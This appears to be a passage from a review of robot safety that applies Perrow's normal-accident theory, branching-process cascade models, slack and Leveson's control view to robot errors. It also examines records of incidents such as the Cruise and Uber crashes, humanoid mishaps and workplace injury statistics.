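
The benchmark measures how often policies complete a task safely, but not how often they would have completed it unsafely, because a violation ends the run. SafeStage, by Luo and colleagues, is better for measuring unsafe completions because it scores success and safety separately. Collision rate is also a rough measure of danger, since a light touch on a perfume bottle and a hard blow to a hand can each end a run. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulated people don't behave unpredictably.

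### Danger after an error

Few studies measure whether a robot becomes more dangerous after an initial error. LIBERO-Safety ends each run at the first violation, such as hitting a protected glass, so it can't measure any escalation that might follow. Liu and colleagues' LIBERO-Recover starts after the error but scores only whether the robot completes the task. *Failing Gracefully* measures what a dropped object hits, but it uses conventional motion planners and doesn't test what a learned policy would do next.

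Researchers could combine these methods by starting a policy from LIBERO-Recover's 2,178 saved failure states and recording contact forces, speeds and damage as it continues. Comparing these runs with runs from the same scenes without the error would show how much the error adds to the danger. Recording each movement would show whether the harm came from the error itself or from what the robot did afterwards. The scenes would also need people, because tests on a tabletop with only bowls and cartons can't measure how often a robot would have hit someone.

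## What theories of cascades and coupling say about robots

Data on how robot errors escalate are scarce, but other industries have a long record of small failures that grew into disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow used that record to explain why some systems are prone to such accidents. Power engineers learned to estimate the size of blackouts from how readily one outage leads to another. Both ideas apply partly to robots.

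### Normal accidents

Perrow's theory grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. As Perrow recounts in *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia article, four things failed there. Three of them had failed before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half of the reactor core melted.

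*Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) traces such events to two properties of a system. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand in time. *Tight coupling* means that processes run fast and nobody can pause them or isolate the part that failed. According to *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012), complexity lets small failures combine and coupling lets the result spread. Perrow considers an accident inevitable in a system with a lot of both, however hard everyone tries to prevent it. He calls such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, even though they are rare.

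One of the book's examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck near New Orleans. The wreck happened to gash the hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The oil could take this path, which nobody had designed, because the rooms were next to each other. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil.

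Perrow defines a *system accident* as one in which several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. In a *component failure accident*, which is far more common, something breaks and the consequences follow in a foreseeable order. For example, if a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, the operator knows what will happen next.

By this standard, the kitchen accident is probably a component failure accident, a kind Perrow considers preventable. A designer can foresee that a robot will knock over a glass, and anyone watching it lift a plate with a glass wedged against it can see the danger. Perrow's distinction depends on what designers and operators could have understood, not on whether the policy detects the danger. A system accident in the same kitchen would need a combination of problems that is harder to foresee, such as water on the camera lens hiding the broken glass from both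 the planner and the monitor that is supposed to catch the planner's mistakes.

### Three robots on Perrow's grid

Perrow sorts systems by both properties. These are some of the placements in *Accidents, Normal*:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

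In a linear system, a failure affects the next step in a known sequence. A dam is linear because its failures are easy to understand, but tightly coupled because nobody can pause the water. A university is complex, but it is loosely coupled because it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

A caged industrial arm belongs in the same category as assembly lines. It repeats a programmed path, so a dropped part has predictable effects. The cage keeps people out, and opening its door normally stops the arm. The rest of the factory can usually tolerate the delay, although a production line without spare parts between stations is more tightly coupled.

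A household robot with a learned policy is much more complex. Perrow's signs of complexity include parts close together, feedback loops, indirect information and limited understanding, and all four apply in the kitchen. The glass stands right by the plate, the robot's movements change what it sees next, the camera cannot measure friction, and nobody can fully predict what the policy will do with an unfamiliar image.

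A household robot's coupling changes from moment to moment. Dirty dishes can be washed later, and a robot on a wide base can usually stop without consequences, so it is loosely coupled most of the time, like a university. Once a glass is sliding toward the edge or the gripper is pressing on a hand, the robot has only a fraction of a second to respond. Perrow describes this shift in everyday mishaps: "The system is suddenly more tightly coupled than we had realized." A walking humanoid is tightly coupled all the time because its balance controller can never pause.

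A fleet of robots that share a floor is even more complex. If they all run the same policy, a puddle that confuses one will probably confuse the others, which Perrow would call a common-mode failure. One robot's spill can also make another slip, and a stalled robot can block an aisle. How tightly the fleet is coupled depends on the spacing. Crowded robots on a shared schedule have the same dangerous combination of complexity and tight coupling as nuclear plants, while robots with separate zones and time to brake are more loosely coupled, closer to universities. Air traffic control loosened its coupling in a similar way, by separating aircraft more reliably.

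A robot fleet also faces a dilemma that Perrow describes for organizations. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs central control, because only the center can see the whole system and act at once, but it also needs local control, because only those nearby understand an unusual failure. For example, a central dispatcher can track every robot's position, but only the robot beside a puddle has a picture of it.

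### Counting failures with a branching process

Engineers who study blackouts use a model that, unlike Perrow's grid, gives numbers, but it ignores how one failure causes the next. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) describes the basic version. An initial outage causes a random number of further outages, each of these does the same, and the cascade ends when a generation contains no outages. The *branching ratio* λ is the average number of outages that each outage causes directly.

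One initial failure leads to an average of λ failures in the next generation, λ² in the one after, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ).

Cascades average two failures, including the first, at λ = 0.5 and ten at λ = 0.9, but most are smaller than average. If the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, as Qi and colleagues assume, 41% of initial failures cause no others even at λ = 0.9. About 19% of cascades reach ten failures or more at λ = 0.9, compared with 1.4% at λ = 0.5.

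At λ = 1, every cascade eventually dies out, but very long ones are common enough to make the expected total number of failures infinite. Above 1, some cascades in the model never die out, including about 31% of them at λ = 1.2. Real cascades still end because eventually nothing is left to fail.

Engineers can estimate λ for power grids from outage records. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) fitted a branching process to a utility's data. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) reports λ = 0.28 for transmission lines, which implies a total of about 1.4 outages for each initial one. Even at this low value, cascading roughly doubled the probability of more than one outage and raised the probability of more than five about tenfold.

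The estimate of λ is the number of later failures divided by the total number of failures. If 100 initial errors by robots led to 40 further failures, λ would be 40/140, or about 0.29. Nobody has made such an estimate for robots.

### Where the analogy strains

λ counts failures without weighing their severity. This matters more for robots than for power grids, because transmission line outages are fairly similar to one another, while a shattered glass is much more serious than a missed grasp. Suppose a robot keeps reaching for a bowl that stays in place, and each try succeeds with probability 0.1. Every miss leads to another with probability 0.9, so λ is 0.9, and a robot that misses once will miss ten times on average, including the first, without harming anyone. Another robot might break one glass, injure someone and stop, which would give a much lower λ. The u in Ross and colleagues' bound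 does measure how serious one mistake can be.

Qi and colleagues handle unlike failures with a table of ratios, one for each pair of types. The numbers below are invented to show how this would work for a robot:

| | Further missed grasps | Further displaced objects |
|---|---|---|
| Each missed grasp causes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Each displaced object causes | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The cascade eventually dies out, even though a displaced object directly causes 1.3 further failures on average, because many of these are missed grasps, which cause fewer failures in turn. Whether a cascade dies out depends on the table's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which failures multiply per generation in the long run. Here it is 0.86, which is below 1. A missed grasp leads to about 4.4 failures in total and a displaced object to about 12.2, each including the first. Initial errors that are equally frequent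 can therefore lead to very different numbers of failures.

The basic model also keeps λ constant, while a robot's λ may rise as the scene gets worse. Liu and colleagues found that policies recovered much less often when an object blocked the way than after a simple miss. If λ started at 0.5 and rose by 0.2 with each generation, the expected sizes of successive generations would be 1, 0.5, 0.35, 0.32, 0.35 and 0.45. The cascade would shrink and then grow again, so an estimate based on the first few failures would be too optimistic.

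Finally, the model treats failures in the same generation as independent. In a kitchen, the same wet counter can cause the gripper to slip, the glass to slide and the camera to produce a misleading image. Shared causes make failures cluster, so long cascades may be more common than we would expect from the average λ.

### Slack

For a robot, the most useful part of Perrow's idea of coupling is time. In an early article, Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), describes loosely coupled systems as having slack, reserve time and resources. For a single robot and a single hazard, slack can be a number of seconds:

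slack = time to harm − (time to detect + time to respond).

Suppose the kitchen robot has just clipped the glass and needs three seconds to grip the plate, lift it and swing it past the person. If a monitor takes one second to detect the problem and the arm takes half a second to stop, the slack is 1.5 seconds. These times are illustrative, but the times to harm in the last two rows of the table follow from the mechanics of a pressing gripper and a falling glass.

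| | Time to harm | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| The loaded arm reaches the person | 3.0 s | 1.5 s |
| The same movement at half speed | 6.0 s | 4.5 s |
| The gripper presses a trapped hand with 140 newtons | 0.56 s | −0.94 s |
| A glass that has slid off the counter hits the floor | 0.43 s | −1.07 s |

Negative slack means this monitor cannot prevent the harm, however accurate it is. A contact sensor that stops the arm within 0.2 seconds would leave 0.36 seconds of slack for the trapped hand. Moving more slowly helps when the robot's own motion brings the danger closer, but not when a glass is already falling.

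Late detection also reduces slack. If the monitor recognizes the wedged glass only when the plate leaves the counter, two seconds after the clip, half a second remains. But if the robot stops while the glass is still resting against the plate, the time to harm has no fixed limit, and a person can move the glass.

The formula is a simplification because all three times vary. A robot with 1.5 seconds of slack on average can still have none when the monitor is slow or the person steps closer. For safety, the share of cases with negative slack matters more than the average.

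### Can anyone measure coupling?

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow's grid does not match the accident record. The grid puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in over 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. They say the grid ranks mining and oil refining lower, but both have had many accidents.

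This comparison is a little unfair to Perrow, because his claim is about system accidents, and overall accident rates mostly reflect component failures. But a theory that predicts rare accidents without saying how rare is hard to refute. Perrow also concedes, in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, that the placements on the grid may partly reflect a rough idea of how often each industry has system accidents. If so, the grid cannot also explain those accidents.

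The more useful objection from Leveson and colleagues is that coupling depends on a system's design, not its industry. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough distance between aircraft to correct mistakes. A household robot likewise has no fixed place on Perrow's grid. The same arm and policy become less tightly coupled if the robot moves slowly, keeps away from people and checks its grip before lifting. Slack measures only coupling in time, and Leveson and colleagues add that engineers also distinguish other kinds, such as coupling through shared data.

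### Organizations that rarely fail

Another group of researchers objected that some organizations run dangerous systems for decades with few accidents. They studied examples such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them *high-reliability organizations*. These organizations look for small signs of trouble, train constantly, and let the people closest to a problem act on it.

Leveson and colleagues doubt that these habits would be enough in other organizations. The organizations studied understood their technology almost completely, changed it slowly and had safety as a main goal. They were also chosen for their good safety records, so it is unclear whether the habits caused those records. Makers of household robots are in a much worse position. They cannot list what a learned policy will do in unfamiliar scenes, they release new versions often, they compete on what the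 robot can do, and the household members around the robot are not trained operators.

Some habits could still transfer, such as investigating every glass a robot clips as a warning, even if nobody got hurt. A company could also copy the aircraft carriers' rule that even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this rule works because flying around again is almost always safe near a carrier. At a busy airport, the same maneuver has brought planes dangerously close to others that were taking off. Similarly, letting anyone stop a robot is a good rule for an arm bolted to a table, but it is riskier for a humanoid in mid-step.

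### Accidents without a failure

Leveson argues that an accident happens when nothing adequately enforces a limit that safety requires. A broken part can be one reason, but accidents also happen when every part works as specified, so she rejects the more basic idea that accidents consist of failures.

Leveson and colleagues' example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed in 1999. When it extended its legs during descent, the sensors produced a brief false signal, which was normal for them. The software interpreted the signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, software and engines all did what their designers had specified, but the designers had overlooked how the parts would interact.

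Every controller, human or automatic, relies on a *process model*, its understanding of the system it controls. Many accidents occur when this model is wrong. The lander's software registered a landing that had not happened. Similarly, a robot's planner may log "glass moved aside" while broken glass lies on the counter. Fixing this problem requires feedback that corrects the model, and a more reliable motor would not help.

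The control view covers cases that a count of failures misses. When a policy moves a coffee can and the bottle on top of it falls, there may be no initial error to start a cascade, but nothing enforced the rule that objects must not fall. The view also shows that the five links from a clipped glass to a cut hand describe one sequence of events without explaining why the robot could lift a load it had not checked and carry it past a person. The explanation may lie in decisions made months earlier, such as training the policy on demonstrations without spills.

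Analysts can describe almost any accident afterwards as inadequate control, so the control view is better at finding missing safeguards than at predicting how often accidents will happen. Predicting their frequency still requires something like λ or slack.

### Applications to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) classed the AI of the time as complex but loosely coupled, because few products connected several models. They expected future AI to become tightly coupled as well, and therefore dangerous, as models began to interact directly. Robot systems such as π0.7 have since become more tightly coupled in one respect, because a planner, an image model and a policy pass their outputs to one another several times a minute or faster.

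Bianchi and colleagues also point out that older translation software worked in separate steps, with checks in between that could catch an error. A single network that does the whole translation has no such checks, and neither does a policy that goes straight from camera images to movements.

They add two properties to Perrow's pair. *Availability* means almost anyone can obtain and run AI models, while few can build a reactor. *Incompleteness* means the models perform only up to a certain level and often fail on unfamiliar data. Both properties fit household robots, which may make the same mistake in thousands of homes. The result would probably be many separate injuries rather than one catastrophe of the kind that concerned Perrow.

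Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening the coupling with a screen that asks the user to confirm an operation. This could work for a robot's subtasks, such as lifting a pot of boiling water, but it cannot work for individual movements at 50 steps per second. People who have to confirm every subtask may also soon stop reading the question.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) turns the theory into a checklist. A person's ability to step in depends on the delay before the AI's output takes effect, how visible the system's state is, how closely someone watches, and how easily that person can correct the problem. The delay corresponds roughly to the time to harm, and the other three determine how long detection and response take. But the checklist records delay only by order of magnitude, such as seconds or minutes, which is too coarse for a kitchen robot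 because 0.4 seconds and 3 seconds call for different safeguards.

They rate coupling on a scale from 1 to 5 but warn that any distinction finer than loose, medium and tight is probably arbitrary. They also warn that instruments can mislead. Two conflicting pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island, and a robot that wrongly explains its own failure could also cause confusion.

Williams and Yampolskiy reconcile Perrow with the high-reliability researchers by drawing on earlier work about *practical drift*, the slow departure of daily practice from written procedure. An organization can run safely for years while people take more and more shortcuts, until an unusual event requires the discipline they have lost. The owner of a household robot might at first keep children out of the kitchen while it works, then stop after a few months without an incident.

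In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical that disasters are unforeseeable. They argue that people usually knew about the dangers but failed to act because of deadlines, incentives or a culture that punished bad news. Perrow partly agrees. *Getting to Catastrophe* attributes Chernobyl and Fukushima to management failures and denies that either was a normal accident.

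Kroll and colleagues' most relevant lesson for robots is that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had performed well in a military aircraft. The version in the MAX differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A robot company would make a similar mistake if it moved a policy with a good record from a slow, light arm to a fast, heavy one without testing the policy on the new arm.

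They also criticize companies for pushing responsibility onto operators and users. A person who is supposed to supervise a robot but has less than a second to react can prevent little and may still get the blame.

### What incident records could test

If Perrow is right, most robot incidents should be component failures that unfold in an understandable sequence. System accidents should be rare, and concentrated in crowded fleets and in robots with several interacting controllers. To test this, investigators would have to rate complexity and coupling from the design before looking at the accident record, which would avoid the circularity that Perrow concedes. It would count against the theory if tightly coupled robots had no more system accidents than others.

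The cascade model makes a more precise prediction. If escalation works as it does in blackouts, most sequences of failures should be short and a few very long, and the same λ should account for both the average length and the extremes. Investigators could test this by listing the failures in each incident in order and noting which one caused which. Estimating λ separately for the second, third and fourth failures would show whether it rises as the scene degrades.

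Timestamps could be used to test whether slack matters. Among robots that make the same initial error, harm should be more common when the hazard develops faster than the robot can detect it and respond. A fast arm near a person should cause harm more often than a slow one, even if both make the same number of errors. If the harm rate depended only on the number of errors, slack would be the wrong thing to measure.

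If Leveson is right, then in a substantial share of incidents no part will have failed and the robot will have done what its designers specified. A report form that only has room to name the failed component would hide these cases.

All of these tests need records of errors that ended harmlessly. Perrow points out that after an accident, investigators blame the conditions they find and rarely look at plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Aviation partly addresses this problem with a confidential reporting system, which by the time of *Normal Accidents* received over 4,000 reports a year of incidents and near accidents. An equivalent system for robots would record even minor incidents, including every time a glass tipped over without hurting anyone.

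## What records of robot incidents show

Most records of robot accidents are too short to test theories of cascades or coupling. They usually include the machine and the injury but not the order in which things went wrong. The records of two self-driving car crashes are exceptions, because the cars logged what their software was doing from one fraction of a second to the next. In both crashes, hand-designed rules determined some of the most important decisions, so the crashes are only a partial guide to robots that run learned policies.

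### A taxi that stopped and drove on

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw the woman into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise taxi ran her over. The taxi stopped, but almost immediately began to pull over and dragged her about 6 meters (20 feet). She suffered severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) released two investigations that it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timelines. Together they give the following sequence:

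1. Initial error. The taxi's software tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. Almost five seconds before the taxi's own impact, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only for conflicts with the taxi's path, not for collisions between others. The taxi went on speeding up and ordered no braking until a quarter of a second before it hit her at 30 kilometers per hour.
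2. Misreading. By then the woman was so close that the laser scanners used for locating the impact could detect only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it and classified the impact as a side collision.
3. Wrong next action. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. A side collision triggered a milder response, which was to stop in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot. The taxi set off again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped.
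4. Further harm. The taxi reached 12 kilometers per hour with the woman underneath. Her body resisted the movement, which made a front wheel spin, and the wheels' measured rotations drifted apart. This mismatch made the software stop the taxi, although it had still not recognized that a person was there. The taxi came to rest 8.8 seconds after it first hit her.

This is escalation in the strict sense, because the taxi's own later action added to the harm. Without the mismatch between the wheels, the taxi might have dragged her farther, up to 30 meters.

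The taxi would probably have stayed where it was if the software had recognized a frontal collision or if the map had been correct. Because two mistakes had to coincide, the crash looks more like one of Perrow's system accidents than the kitchen example does. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, which also fits Leveson's point that parts can work as specified and still produce an accident together. But any designer could have foreseen the danger that a pedestrian might end up under a car.

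A learned model caused only part of the failure. It predicted how people and vehicles would move, but did not predict that the woman might end up in the taxi's lane. The taxi drove on because of a collision protocol that matches a stopping maneuver to the type of impact. The protocol appears to have been ordinary software acting on a wrong input. A learned policy could make the same kind of mistake, but this crash doesn't show how often one would.

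The two analyses differ on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Koopman concludes that stopping in time was physically possible. Exponent calculated that, to avoid hitting her, the taxi would have had to issue a brake command by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

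The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, in full view of the taxi's cameras. By Exponent's own figure, that left about 2.1 seconds in which to start braking. A car that reacts only when someone lands in front of it would have had no time to spare, but software that slows down when it detects a collision in the next lane could have prevented the impact. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's more pessimistic conclusion.

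The sequence would have been easiest to interrupt at the first stop, when the taxi was standing still. If it had stayed there, it would have affected traffic only by blocking a lane. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed a remote operator's permission to move, because it had just lost track of a pedestrian whom another car had hit. Operators connected within five seconds, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. The steps were so tightly coupled only because the software left a twentieth of a second between stopping and driving on, which nothing about the physical situation required.

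The software had further chances to correct its error while the car was dragging the woman. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. Five seconds passed between the first recorded wheel spin and the final stop. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would have checked before driving on.

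### A pedestrian with no history

On March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had classified her:

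| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
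| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software used an object's earlier positions and the typical goal for that kind of object to predict where it was going. But whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but after most of these changes the software treated her as stationary again. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

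Uber's software had a memory, but a rule stopped the software from using it just when the object was hardest to identify, so the effect was similar to that of a robot policy without memory.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then withheld braking for one second, as designed. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake hard unnecessarily, and it expected the operator to handle real emergencies. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make one less severe. It sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. A fifth of a second later, the car hit Herzberg at 63 kilometers per hour.

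The decisive errors came earlier. Uber limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 meters to stop from its speed of 72 kilometers per hour. It was still about 50 meters away when the software first labeled the pedestrian a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. With a correct prediction at that moment, the car could have stopped just in time, but only if the software had acted on it in less than half a second.

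The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's setup switched off during automated driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 kilometers per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

Uber had switched off Volvo's system because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no rule for deciding between conflicting commands from the two systems. Adding a safeguard can therefore create new interactions, as Perrow would expect. After the crash, however, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving, so these problems were solvable.

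That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also described her distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation that usually works. Uber's software relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but she had stopped monitoring it.

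*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) traces these weaknesses to how Uber was organized. Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one five months earlier. It had no manager dedicated to road-test safety, and new software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of closed-track tests. Operators who noticed a safety problem could not halt the testing.

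Learning may have played a part in the unstable labels, but the NTSB's account does not point to a learned driving policy. Discarding the tracking history, delaying the brakes and not braking when that would only soften a crash were all design decisions. Uber later changed all three, which it could do by altering particular rules. That is harder with a policy whose behavior is spread across billions of parameters.

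The crash also differs from the one in San Francisco because the first contact was already fatal, so the car did not turn a minor accident into a major one. It continued toward a person while its description of her kept changing, so the case is better evidence of how a machine can fail to notice an error than of how it behaves afterwards.

### A warehouse fire and a thrashing humanoid

Public accounts of other robot incidents are much less detailed. On July 16, 2021, three robots collided on the storage grid of a grocery warehouse in Erith, southeast London, and a fire broke out. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to the collision and reports damage to less than 1% of the grid. Nobody was injured, and the site was operating again two days later.

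London Fire Brigade's *Fire at commercial property* (2021) reports that about 100 firefighters attended the fire caused by the collision, around 800 staff had to leave the building, and it took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control. The two accounts are compatible, since a small fire deep inside a storage grid can be hard to reach.

This could be a good example of a small error with large consequences, but Ocado Group does not explain why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire. The first mistake may have come from traffic software, a sensor or a worn part, and there is no evidence that a learned policy was involved. Once the fire started, it could spread without any further decisions by the robots. Sprinklers and other fire protection, much of it installed after a safety review in 2019, kept the damage to a small part of the grid.

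The violent thrashing of a Unitree H1 humanoid in 2025 better fits a policy acting out of distribution. Its operators were developing fighting robots that people would control remotely with virtual reality headsets. One of them, Cix Liv, explains in VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* that they had run "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground".

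If this explanation is correct, the first error was made by the people who switched on a policy in a situation it was not suited to. When a policy trained to move with the ground underfoot pushes down with a leg and meets no resistance, it may respond as if the robot were losing its balance, making bigger movements that also fail. A balance controller overreacts to a missing foothold in much the same way. In a 47-kilogram robot, such movements are dangerous to anyone within reach.

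The details of this mechanism are inferred, because Liv's remark is a single sentence without sensor records. If the inference is right, the operators could have prevented the sequence with a check that kept the policy from starting until the feet were carrying the robot's weight.

VnExpress reports that another H1 had thrashed while hanging from a crane in a Chinese factory in May of that year, startling engineers nearby. The resemblance suggests that hanging robots are a recurring problem, though two videos are too few to show how common it is. Of the incidents described so far, Liv's is the only one in which a policy that directly controlled the robot's movements seems to have produced the dangerous behavior, and it is among the least well documented.

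### Humanoids in 2026

In June 2026, a video circulated of a Unitree G1 humanoid kicking a child in the stomach during a public demonstration in China's Xinjiang region. The child doubled over and fell but was not seriously injured, according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). The article also states that engineers described the robot as working "as intended", but it does not name them.

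If the engineers are right, the robot harmed the child without making any initial error. It performed a spinning kick as intended, and the child was standing within range. In Leveson's terms, nothing enforced a safe distance between the robot and its audience. A rope around the performance area could have done so without a software change.

Alternatively, the robot may have drifted from its planned position or turned too far. In that case there was an initial error, and the phrase "as intended" is misleading. Investigators could determine whether this happened from the robot's movement log, but not from the video.

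Another video, from August, shows a robot sprinting during practice for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. It crossed the finish line without slowing down, ran into a padded wall, staggered backward with rapid steps, and fell, giving off a shower of sparks from its hip. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, notes that footage from several angles suggests the crash was real, although the magazine Futurism could not confirm it. In a separate video, a new Unitree robot also failed to brake after a practice run and hit an electrical box.

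The sprint is a small cascade. The robot failed to stop, lost its balance in the collision, tried and failed to recover, and damaged its body in the fall. But much of this would have happened to any fast machine that hit a wall. The video can't show whether the robot had detected the wall, whether a policy kept it running, or whether the rapid steps made the fall worse.

Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg in October after a failed side flip at a conference in Hangzhou, one day after the company unveiled it. Three days later, Global Times had received no explanation from Unitree (*Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo*, 2026). Without test data, users on Chinese social media could only guess at the cause, blaming the motion software, the mechanical design or the strength of the materials.

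The robots in these incidents were all performing or racing, partly because entertainment is still a large market for humanoids and partly because audiences film these events. With tens of thousands of humanoids shipped in 2026, a handful of videos cannot show how often such robots hurt people. The videos also don't show a household robot making a handling error that grows into an injury, as in the kitchen example.

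### Injury and death statistics

Official injury records cover many more cases, mostly involving industrial robots. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in a national census of fatal work injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 accidents in severe injury reports submitted to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection, drawn from insurance claims that include many minor injuries.

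| | Years | Cases | Share involving mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne, US deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 | 17% |
| Sanders and colleagues, severe US injuries | 2015–2022 | 77 | 30% |
| Suresh and colleagues, Ohio claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 6% |

The counts overlap in time and use different thresholds, so it makes no sense to add them up.

According to the records, a robot moving under its own power hit or trapped the worker in 32 of the 41 deaths. Maintenance was involved in 24 of them, and in 12 of those the work was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In a typical case that Layne cites, a worker entered the enclosure of a die-casting robot without first shutting off its power, and the arm struck him. In the earliest known US case, in 1979, a robot arm at a car plant hit a worker and continued its job, and nobody found him for half an hour.

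These accidents fit Perrow's expectation that most accidents unfold in an order people can understand. A robot that repeats a programmed movement will hit whoever stands in its path. The robot's software usually did nothing unexpected, and the failure was letting a person and a powered machine share a space. These records are weak evidence for Perrow, though, because they are so short that a complicated accident would probably look simple in them too.

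Sanders and colleagues found that severe injuries from stationary robots were mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while those from mobile robots were mostly broken legs and feet. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, a figure that could refer to people or body parts, and the 23 with mobile robots caused 27. Designers can use these findings to decide which parts of the body to protect, but they would need other evidence to decide which errors to prevent.

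The Ohio claims show how broad the term "robot-related" can be. Contact with objects or equipment accounts for 58% of them. Another 21% involve overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, and 11% are falls, slips and trips. The robot had no power in at least 19% of the claims, which rules out escalation in those cases. Only 34 claims, or 3.2%, clearly involved robots that Suresh and colleagues classed as autonomous or automatic.

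Robot-related claims in Ohio also fell by 51% over the 20 years, even though robots became more common worldwide. Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards and better technology contributed. The decline is encouraging for factories, where employers can train workers and fence off machines, but it provides little evidence about homes, where people walk past the robot all day.

None of the three studies reports what share of its records describes the steps from a robot's first error to the injury. That share is probably small. Each Ohio claim has a description of only one to three sentences. In 55% of the claims, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they could not tell whether it had power. These details are usually easier to record than the order of a robot's decisions.

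Suresh and colleagues describe a claim in which a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel moved and ran over his hand. The description identifies the hazard and the injury, but not why the wheel moved. The vehicle may have resumed its route, reacted to a sensor or responded to the switch, and each possibility would call for a different fix.

The fatality records became more detailed over the period Layne studied. In the first half, 53% of them included the type of robot, compared with 91% in the second half. But the type of robot doesn't show what the robot did. The sets of incident records also end in 2017, 2020 and 2022, before vision-language-action models came into use, so they can't show whether learned policies are dangerous.

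Between September 2016 and the fatal crash, Uber logged 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in automated mode, according to the NTSB. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, mostly from behind. In two others, a passing pedestrian vandalized a stationary test car.

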